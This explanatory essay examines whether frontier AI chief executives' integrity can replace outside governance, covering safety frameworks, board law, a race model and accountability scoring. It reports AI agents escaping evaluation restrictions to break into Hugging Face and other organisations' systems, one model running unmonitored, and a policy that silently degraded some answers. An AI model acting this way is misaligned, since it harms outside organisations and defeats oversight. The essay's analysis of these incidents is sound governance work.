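# Trust in AI company leaders: can a chief executive's integrity and incentives replace outside governance?

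## Who decides at an AI company, and who can overrule them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At each company, a small group led by a chief executive decides how fast to build new models and when to release them. Those decisions affect people who have no say in the company. For example, a model that is good at repairing software can also find security flaws in a hospital's software. Researchers and officials who work on AI governance (the rules and institutions that control how companies build and use AI) disagree about how much to rely on the chief executive's character. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing who holds which power, which is easiest to see by following one decision through a company: whether to release a model that may be dangerous.

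### From the safety team to the chief executive

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its procedure for this decision in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a safety framework, a company's own published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI set two thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a danger with no precedent and needs safeguards during development as well.

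Staff test the model and write up the results. If the model looks likely to cross a threshold, they also describe how harm could occur, which safeguards exist, how well those work and how much risk remains. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones.

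All of this is advice to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. That person makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Altman or his designate also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. The group also recommends changes to the framework, and Altman or his designate decides whether to adopt them.

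There is a sensible reason for this, because somebody has to decide, and a committee with a veto can block things for bad reasons as well as good ones. Still, the chief executive can remove the people who check his judgement. The same is true of the testers further down. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, management decides how to organise the testers.

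OpenAI soon had to use the procedure. On 7 August 2026 it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet new security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical cyber level according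 to OpenAI's *Safety overview*. At the end of the month OpenAI confirmed that it would not release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

So the chain can reject a release as well as approve one, and it can cause expensive delays. But in August it had no fixed standard to apply. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard. Its illustrative safeguards stop at High, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that most of the text dates to December 2023. Astra may already have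 reached Critical by the time OpenAI announced a rewrite. OpenAI therefore had to work out what "safe enough" meant for a model it had already built, and the people who worked it out answered to the person who would decide on the release.

### The board, the shareholders and the state

Above the chief executive sits the board of directors. A board appoints the chief executive, sets the pay, approves the largest transactions and can dismiss the person it appointed. It does not run the company from day to day, and most of what it knows comes from the managers it supervises. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the board can demand reports and review release decisions, and the board can reverse them. For a reversal to happen, directors have to learn of the problem in time and then be willing to overrule the person they put in charge. (OpenAI's board went further in November 2023 and dismissed Altman,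 who was back within days.)

The law constrains directors but leaves them wide discretion. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware directors owe two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a business decision that informed, disinterested directors made in good faith. Directors owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so someone injured by a released model may be able to sue the company for damages but cannot sue its directors for breaching them.

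Shareholders normally elect the board, but a shareholder's voting power can differ from their economic ownership, which is their share of the company's value. Under a dual-class structure, some shares, usually the founders', carry extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and investors own the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has voting control, meaning enough votes to decide shareholder matters, with 100 of the 190 votes (about 53 per cent), but bears only a tenth of any loss. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have share classes with unequal votes.

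A majority of shareholder votes may not give founders control of the board. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, but the financially disinterested trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI's equity and appoints and removes every director of the commercial company.

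Directors' duties depend on the organization's legal form. The directors of an ordinary corporation work for the long-run benefit of its shareholders. They may spend money on safety, and often have good commercial reasons to, but they need to connect the spending to the company's interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. In practice, this protects directors who give up profit for safety more than it forces them to do so, because in Delaware only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance. A nonprofit has no owners to receive its profits. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general, acting for the public, can sue them if they abandon it.

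Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model, according to Stokel-Walker. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets the threshold for a serious risk at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. For how deployment decisions are made, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which leaves those decisions to the chief executive. Both legal regimes push a company to write down its procedure,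 publish at least a summary and report serious incidents. Regulators can impose penalties afterwards, but neither regime requires their approval before a release.

In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most frontier companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This is about right for the period before a release, when stopping is easiest, but it goes a little too far for the period after a release, when regulators and courts have some power to intervene.

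### Two ways the decision can go wrong

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and the two have different interests and information. Shareholders want a valuable company; the chief executive may also want fame or a place in history, and knows far more about the models than any shareholder does. Much of the governance structure described above exists to narrow these differences. Boards monitor the executive, shares in the company tie the executive's wealth to the owners', and the threat of dismissal reduces some of the remaining conflict. The problem recurs at every level, since the board relies on the chief executive's account of a model and the chief executive relies on the testers'.

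An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. It can make releasing a model worthwhile for a company's shareholders even when it is a bad bet for everyone together. To take invented numbers, suppose that a release would earn a company worth $500 billion another $10 billion, with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the accident would cost them at most $500 billion, or $5 billion on average once multiplied by its probability. The release is therefore worth at least $5 billion to them. For everyone together, leaving aside what customers gain, it is worth $10 billion minus $20 billion, a loss of $10 billion. Owners might also be too cautious if a model would speed up medical research but the company could capture only a small share of the benefit.

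People often confuse these two problems, but they have different remedies. In the example, a chief executive who serves the shareholders perfectly will release the model, and better monitoring by shareholders would make the release more likely. The outsiders who stand to lose did not hire the chief executive and have no position in the company from which to object, so their protection has to come from the law, a purpose written into the company's charter, or the chief executive's own conscience.

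### What trust would have to do

Reliance on conscience is a form of trust, and the word covers several things that need separate evidence.

A leader with good intentions wants what is best for the public and would accept a personal or commercial loss to achieve it.

A leader's integrity does not guarantee competence, as events at OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got past the network restrictions in OpenAI's internal evaluations and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Constantin reported that the model that escaped was not being monitored because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the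 company had underestimated what it could do. This is alarming even if everyone acted in good faith, because a sincere leader who misjudges a model can release it believing it is safe.

The remaining sense is reliability under pressure, meaning whether someone will keep a commitment when a rival is about to launch and the money is already spent. As an example of the spending involved, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Safeguards also use computing power, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent of the computing power it monitors. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI judges the overall risk not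 meaningfully higher, acknowledges the change in public and stays more protective than the rival. A reliable leader would use this clause rarely and honestly, but kind words or technical brilliance in quiet times are weak evidence that a particular leader would do so.

The question is whether a chief executive's integrity and incentives can replace outside governance, meaning checks held by people whom the company's leaders neither appoint nor pay. Almost nobody denies that integrity helps. An honest chief executive gives regulators accurate reports and outside testers real access, which makes the outside checks work better. The claim that integrity and incentives can replace those checks is much stronger. It means that release decisions would still be good enough without them, even when the chief executive is mistaken and everyone who reports to him defers, and even under the next chief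 executive.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to matter, and to answer for it if they fail to. They also separate answerability, the duty to explain oneself, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to a consequence such as a correction or a sanction. A chief executive of great integrity may explain every decision fully even though nobody can reverse it. A defender of the trusted leader can reply that consequences are only a means to good decisions, so a leader who makes good decisions anyway does not need them. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone could identify such a leader in advance.

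Some people think a leader with proven integrity and the right incentives can be left to make these decisions inside the company, even on a concentrated path, where one company or very few keep a clear lead. Others think nobody should hold such power without being accountable to someone outside the company who can reverse or penalise their decisions, or remove them. A third group would restrain the chief executive through the company's ownership structure, using a nonprofit, a public benefit charter or a body of disinterested trustees.

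## The case for relying on leaders' integrity and incentives

On 15 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta each argued that AI companies can keep their own technology safe. Two of them spoke at Dreamforce, Salesforce's yearly conference in San Francisco, and the third posted on X. In the week before, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had warned that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then published an essay urging them to slow their most powerful models until safety work caught up, according to Umoh in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*.

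### What the chief executives said

Altman told the Dreamforce audience that "the world should trust that we are going to do the right thing", because it is the right thing and because the people in charge "feel the magnitude of this". Martin (2026), in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, reports that he also thought the companies could regulate themselves. He promised that they would "slow down or stop" if their work on safety and alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers and users intend, ever failed to stay well ahead of what the models can do. Martin's report appeared in a small British magazine, but a Bloomberg story, reprinted as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026), gives a similar account and quotes Altman as "very confident" that the industry can do this safely. Constantin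 (2026), in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, notes that Salesforce put a recording of the conversation on YouTube.

In the same conversation, Altman conceded that the world was right to fear that some AI companies "could get too much power". Constantin reports that Altman named this and loss of control as the two big dangers. Altman also compared AI with aviation. According to 赵, in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, Altman credited the safety of air travel to accident reporting, long experience and supervision by federal agencies. The comparison is odd for a defender of self-regulation, since no airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a public authority has certified it.

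Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips to most of the industry and so profits when its customers build faster. He went further than Altman, saying "We don't need new laws or regulations", and wanted companies to decide for themselves whether to release a new model, according to Martin. He called safety an engineering problem. He said a company that loses confidence in a product should pause and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

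Meta's Mark Zuckerberg emphasized incentives more than character. He wrote on X that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". Companies also face "significant liability if their models cause harm". CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) interpreted this to mean that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act alone, and saw it as a break with the leaders who wanted a joint slowdown. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, made the liability argument more bluntly. According to the headline of his interview with Herrera (2026), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, AI companies should regulate themselves or get sued.

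Zuckerberg's argument is the most interesting of the three because it would work even for a leader nobody likes. But courts enforce liability, and courts are part of outside governance. Someone who relies on lawsuits has therefore accepted an outside check and is arguing that it should come after the harm instead of before the release. Customers reward a model for doing what they want. A burglar and a hospital administrator both want an obedient agent, and when the burglar is the customer, the market by itself gives a company no reason to prefer the hospital's interests. Customers do punish unreliable products, so companies have a real incentive to prevent failures that users notice, but a much weaker one to prevent harms to third parties.

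### Five premises

Altman appealed to good intentions and Zuckerberg to self-interest, and both assumed that a company is free to act on them. To get from there to the conclusion that leaders can make release decisions without outside checks, a defender needs something like this:

1. The leader means well, and would accept a loss to avoid harming the public.
2. The leader's own interests favour safety too, so that doing the right thing doesn't require constant sacrifice.
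3. The leader has enough control over the company, and enough freedom from rivals, to act on these motives.
4. All of this lasts, through commercial pressure and a change of leader.
5. People outside the company can know all this about a particular leader before they have to depend on it.

The best evidence of a leader's good intentions is a choice that sacrifices something. Altman told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that "we will not put the world in harm's way" to get the benefits of AI, and that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible safety case (a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that people can control and monitor it). OpenAI did pause training in August and hold back its largest planned run. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said of that decision in Sources'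 *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Meta also delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns. Both companies gave something up, so these delays were more than talk, but they lasted weeks or months and neither company lost its place in the industry. What Altman's former directors and colleagues said about him in and after November 2023 is more direct evidence of his intentions than his public statements.

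Whether a leader's interests favour safety depends partly on what the leader owns. Altman has no equity in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) quotes him telling Vanity Fair that if the share price drops, "then it falls". A leader without shares has less reason to rush a release to please investors, but having no shares doesn't give him a reason to be careful, since he also loses less money if the release goes badly. He still cares about his reputation and power, and still fears a disaster that would hurt him along with everyone else. Whether these incentives together match the public's interest can partly be calculated.

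The companies disagree about how much control a chief executive has over safety when rivals don't cooperate. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta delayed Muse without first calling on anyone else to do the same. Altman said at Dreamforce that no company should make its safety depend on what rivals do. Yet the limits Amodei proposed depend on industry-wide coordination, which Umoh takes as an admission that safety concerns conflict with commercial and geopolitical competition. The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about less careful rivals also suggests such a conflict. If Amodei is right, a chief executive could have complete authority inside the company and still be unable to slow down much. The natural test of this is whether the companies have kept their safety promises once doing so became expensive.

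The claim that leaders' integrity and incentives will last is harder to check, because the evidence covers only the past. In November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed him, Altman said that AI didn't yet need heavy regulation. Once a model could do the work of a whole company, and later a whole country, he thought "maybe we do want some collective global supervision" (Fortune, 2023). By September 2026, models could write complicated software and prove famous open theorems, and he was asking the world to trust the industry. He might reasonably reply that no model yet does the work of a whole company.

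Altman's statements over the following weeks are also hard to interpret. On 3 September he expected OpenAI "to be paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", as quoted in The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*. Eleven days later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted that shifting focus to safety would have a downside. By 5 October he was pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development and saying that the benefits justify some risks, according to Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. I don't think this was a reversal, because the risks he was willing to accept in October were misuse, scams and hacks, and one can accept some of those while refusing to gamble on losing control of a model.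 But his promise to slow down has no fixed trigger, so an outsider couldn't easily tell whether he had broken it or changed his judgement.

Outsiders cannot see whether a chief executive feels "the magnitude of this." They can see a delayed release, but a purely selfish chief executive would also have reasons to hold back a model that failed its tests, such as lawsuits, bad press and nervous customers. A decision helps identify a trustworthy leader only when an untrustworthy one would have decided differently. Such cases are rare, and in most of them the relevant facts stay inside the company. OpenAI's board had far better access than the public does, so the events of 2023 are good evidence on whether even insiders can judge a leader.

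These premises don't all carry equal weight. Good intentions and good incentives can each make up for weakness in the other, so a defender needs only one of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. Then there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the two motives is present, but only a 64 per cent chance that there is both enough control and enough durability. The chance of all this holding together is about 61 per cent. Knowledge has a different role, because a good leader whom nobody can identify still makes good decisions. It determines whether the public has grounds for its trust or has simply been lucky. In practice the premises are surely correlated, but the arithmetic suggests that most of the argument about whether Altman or Amodei is a good person concerns the part of the case that is already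 strongest.

### Compared with what?

A defender can accept odds like these and still hold the view, because any alternative also rests on assumptions. A regulator would have to understand the model, hear about the danger in time, decide quickly, and resist pressure from politicians and the companies. The strongest case for trusting leaders is that their judgement, though imperfect, is better than whatever would replace it.

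Company leaders can also act faster than legislatures. In August OpenAI restricted the internal use of Astra and paused training before most legislatures could have held a hearing. Rules can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and by August 2026 the framework was no longer adequate for Astra. A company can rewrite such a document in weeks, but a statute is far harder to change. This is a strong argument against writing detailed technical rules into law, but a weaker one against an agency with standing powers, which can act within hours, as aviation authorities do when they ground an aircraft.

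Defenders also argue that the people who trained a new model know the most about it, and that an official who arrives later will depend on what they tell him. The Hugging Face breach weakens this argument a little, because OpenAI's experts had underestimated their own model and left it unmonitored, though an outsider might not have done better. Outsiders with access can also acquire some of the same knowledge, and Zuckerberg himself recommended in his post that companies bring in independent evaluators.

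A chief executive who is free from pressure by short-term investors can spend money on safeguards that won't pay off for years, if ever. Zuckerberg's extra votes at Meta give him this freedom, and Anthropic's prospectus similarly presents its founders as stewards. But the same freedom keeps investors from removing a founder who is reckless rather than careful.

The last practical argument is distrust of the state, which for some people is the main one. Governments have armies, police and intelligence services, so a power to approve or block AI models would go to institutions that already hold more coercive power than any company. Officials could use it to favour friendly firms or to decide which opinions a chatbot may express. Large companies could lobby for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. These are good reasons to worry about a single licensing office answering to one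 politician, but weaker reasons to leave the decision with a single chief executive, because someone who fears unchecked power in a ministry should also fear it in a company. Liberals who distrust the state usually want to divide power among courts, legislatures and agencies, whereas relying on a trusted leader leaves it with one person.

### Why a large lead might help

Some people add that relying on leaders' integrity and incentives works best when one developer is so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. Zuckerberg does not make this argument. He wrote in August 2026 that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss, as quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). His faith in competition is hard to reconcile with the case for concentration. If rivalry makes companies safer, then having one dominant developer reduces safety, but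 if rivalry makes them cut corners, the market can't be relied on to keep them safe. Both may be partly true, since competition rewards safety that customers can see and punishes slow precautions that they can't.

The best-known formal argument for the value of a lead is *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters to the outcome relative to cutting corners.

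How much risk a team will take depends on how much it minds losing to a rival. The paper sets the value of a team's own safe victory at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's safe victory as much as its own. At e = 1, it considers that outcome as bad as a disaster, so it has a strong incentive to take risks to win.

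Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best is ahead of the second best by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), in other words when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore takes precautions up to that point and no further. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the winner's safety is

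s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The leader would like to be more careful, but if it chose a safety of 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.3 by conceding and almost 0.5 by dropping its own safety to just under 0.5 and winning, so the runner-up would overtake. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. Once the lead reaches 0.5, no rival can gain by overtaking the leader, which therefore takes every precaution.

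The same formula also allows full safety with the small lead of 0.1 if enmity falls to 0.1, because the runner-up then has little to gain from a desperate gamble. People who cite the paper in favour of concentration seldom mention this. An agreement among rivals to share the benefits of AI, or better relations between them, could in principle make AI development as safe as a large lead would, without making anybody dominant.

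Adding teams generally increases the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second by an average of 1/3 with two teams but only 1/6 with five, which leaves less room for caution. But when each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low, a third team can slightly reduce the danger, because the best of three teams is on average more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team chooses more safety.

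The authors were surprised to find that information can also be dangerous. A team that knows no capabilities at all, including its own, chooses s = μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams. A team that knows only its own chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). (Both stop at 1.) The consequences, for two teams with an enmity of 0.5, come out as follows:

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, μ = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, μ = 3 |
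|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 78% | 8% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 16% |

In both columns, teams are safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and one that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But more information doesn't always add danger in the table. When skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

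This result is a poor argument for corporate secrecy because the model leaves out the ways information could be useful. It has no regulator who could act on a disclosure and no agreement that rivals could verify. Teams choose once, simultaneously, and cannot communicate. Safety and speed trade off at a fixed rate, although a control technique can also make an AI system more useful. Only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas real companies release dangerous systems one after another. Capabilities are drawn at random, so the model does not account for how a company gets a large lead. A company that got ahead by cutting corners for years is unlikely to change its culture once it has the lead.

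### Being able to wait and choosing to

The most serious objection concerns what the leader does once it is safely ahead. In the paper, a team with a large enough lead always takes full precautions, because the only downside of precautions is the risk of losing the race, and because the team correctly estimates the chance of disaster and gives that disaster its full weight. A large lead removes the pressure from rivals but no other reason to hurry.

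Suppose that full precautions would delay the product and lose the leader a tenth of the value of winning, and that he believes skipping them would bring only a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. His expected loss is 5 per cent if he skips them and 10 per cent if he takes them, so he skips them, however large his lead. If the true chance of disaster is 40 per cent, his sincerity does not make that choice any safer. A leader who understood the danger but cared mainly about his own gains might make the same choice for a worse reason.

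Defenders can reasonably reply that nobody claimed a lead was sufficient, only that it makes good character effective. A well-meaning chief executive in a close race may have to choose between being careful and being first, and one who is far ahead doesn't. This is right, and it explains why the race model and the five premises depend on each other. A lead gives the chief executive the freedom to be careful, but they will use it only if they have the motives the premises describe. A concentrated path therefore also makes the outcome depend more heavily on one person. In a field of several companies, a reckless leader may lose staff and customers to a more careful rival, but a company with no serious rival doesn't face that discipline.

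OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 does not fully support either side. The company slowed down while competing with Anthropic, so some caution is possible without a commanding lead. The breach that preceded the pause came from a misjudgement about what a model could do, and a longer lead would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to check for this.

### One Western project?

The same dispute arises on a larger scale over whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's 2018 charter included a voluntary version of this idea, a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first.

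Later proposals gave the state a much bigger role. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take over the development of superintelligence in something like the Manhattan Project. He thought a healthy lead over China would give extra time to solve safety problems, which applies the race model's reasoning to countries. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended funding a programme of this kind.

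The argument for a large lead supports concentration, but it does not by itself support relying on a trusted chief executive. Aschenbrenner thought leaving superintelligence to a start-up was absurd. Someone can accept every step of the argument and conclude that a public body should hold the lead.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, also from 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued that merging would end the race between Western companies but have an unclear effect on the race with China. Pooled computing power could lengthen the West's lead, but a merged project might be slower without competition, or might frighten China into a larger effort of its own. They were similarly unsure about security, because one project is easier to guard than five and can expect more help from the government, but is also a more valuable target for spies. They tentatively opposed merging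 because it would concentrate power. A single project would have fewer rivals and fewer independent institutions able to restrain it, which matters a great deal if someone could use advanced AI to seize control of a state.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A visible attempt to gain a decisive lead might provoke rival states into sabotaging it, because they couldn't count on the winner's good intentions. In the race model, rivals can respond to a leader only by speeding up. In their account, a lead too large to overtake gives rivals a reason to attack it instead, and an American chief executive's integrity would reassure the Chinese government only if it could verify that integrity.

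## The case for accountability to people outside the company

Even if everyone, in Beijing as well as in Washington, could verify a chief executive's integrity, many people would still object to leaving the decisions about the most capable AI to that person. They would object partly because honest people make mistakes too, but part of their objection would remain even if the chief executive never made one.

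### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. The slave seems unfree even though nobody interferes with his choices, because he can do as he likes only while the master's mood lasts, and he would be wise to keep the master happy. Pettit calls the master's power domination, the capacity to interfere in someone's choices at will when that person has no control over it. On his account, people are free when nobody has this capacity over them.

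A kinder master would not solve the slave's problem, because he would be less likely to interfere but would still have the power to do so. Citizens of a democracy also face plenty of interference, such as taxation, but they have some control over it because they can vote, sue and protest.

Suppose a new AI model could break into a hospital's software. The chief executive can release the model without the hospital's consent. His good character makes a harmful release less likely but gives the hospital no say in the decision. A dissatisfied customer can switch to another company, but the hospital never chose to deal with this one. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that technology companies wield power "once reserved for nation-states". Democracies use elections and courts to hold that kind of power accountable.

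Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a smaller example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had a policy that could silently make its model's answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make", not the policy itself. A defender of Anthropic can say that the company listened to the researchers, but Pettit would answer that it was free to ignore them.

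Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object to Pettit that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes little freedom away. Thomas Simpson argues that a large enough crowd could always gang up on anybody, so on Pettit's view everyone would be dominated all the time. Simpson's objection is weaker in the case of a chief executive, who can approve a release in an afternoon, because a crowd would have to coordinate thousands of strangers.

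Pettit's argument applies best to things a company does to people on purpose, such as cutting off a customer or changing what a widely used chatbot will discuss, because he mostly has deliberate interference in mind. It applies less well to accidents, such as carelessly releasing a model with an unnoticed flaw, and the safety frameworks are mostly about accidents.

### Scoring the companies' promises

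Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turned Pettit's idea into a test and applied it to six existing arrangements. The test is whether the people affected by a decision can in practice challenge it, have someone review it and get it overturned. Rost also asked five other questions about each arrangement, and gave each answer one of four grades: strong, adequate, strained or failing. The AI companies' voluntary commitments, which include their safety frameworks and the promises they made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, failed on four of the six. These are the grades on the three questions closest to this dispute:

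| Arrangement | Accountability to an independent body | Power to correct or halt the AI | Control by the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| US regulation of AI in medical devices | Strong | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections | Strong | Strained | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
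| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The bottom row was almost bound to fail, because a promise that a company can rewrite whenever it likes gives outsiders no control. The comparison with the other rows is more informative, because it shows that outside regulation by itself doesn't remove the problem. No arrangement scored "strong" for the control it gives the people affected, and only medical devices reached "adequate". The British institute has the expertise to test frontier models but cannot require a change or block a release. Rost graded it below the companies on correction because they can at least halt their own models.

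Rost discloses that one person designed this test and did all the grading. He also points out that the companies' low grades may be due to the commitments being voluntary, not to how capable their models are. "Failing" on accountability is also a little harsh now that European and Californian regulators can penalise some lapses afterwards.

### Mistakes, changes of heart and successors

Someone who rejects Pettit's argument may still accept one based on the risk of error. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political philosophers should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule. On this view, it is worth looking for a trustworthy chief executive, but the system should still work if the search fails.

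Even a small error rate adds up over many releases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest and able chief executive badly misjudges 2 per cent of major releases. Over 20 releases, the chance of at least one such error is about 33 per cent. An outside reviewer who catches half of these errors lowers it to about 18 per cent. The reviewer can do this without being wiser than the chief executive, as long as they make different mistakes. A reviewer who sees only what the company provides will tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. A reviewer will also block some safe releases, so the check is worth having only where the accidents it prevents would do more harm than the delays it causes.

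In summer 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the evidence but looked for it only after another company's admission. A defender of self-regulation can fairly point out that no outsider compelled either company to act. But the example gives reason to doubt that the people closest to a model will notice what it does.

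Leaders also change over time, and when a careful founder leaves, the successor inherits the authority the company gave that founder, along with the habit of deferring to whoever holds the office. Ordinary corporate governance addresses this through practices such as succession planning and boards that can restrain a dominant individual. Whitehead (2026), in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have all departed from these practices and adopted their own rules.

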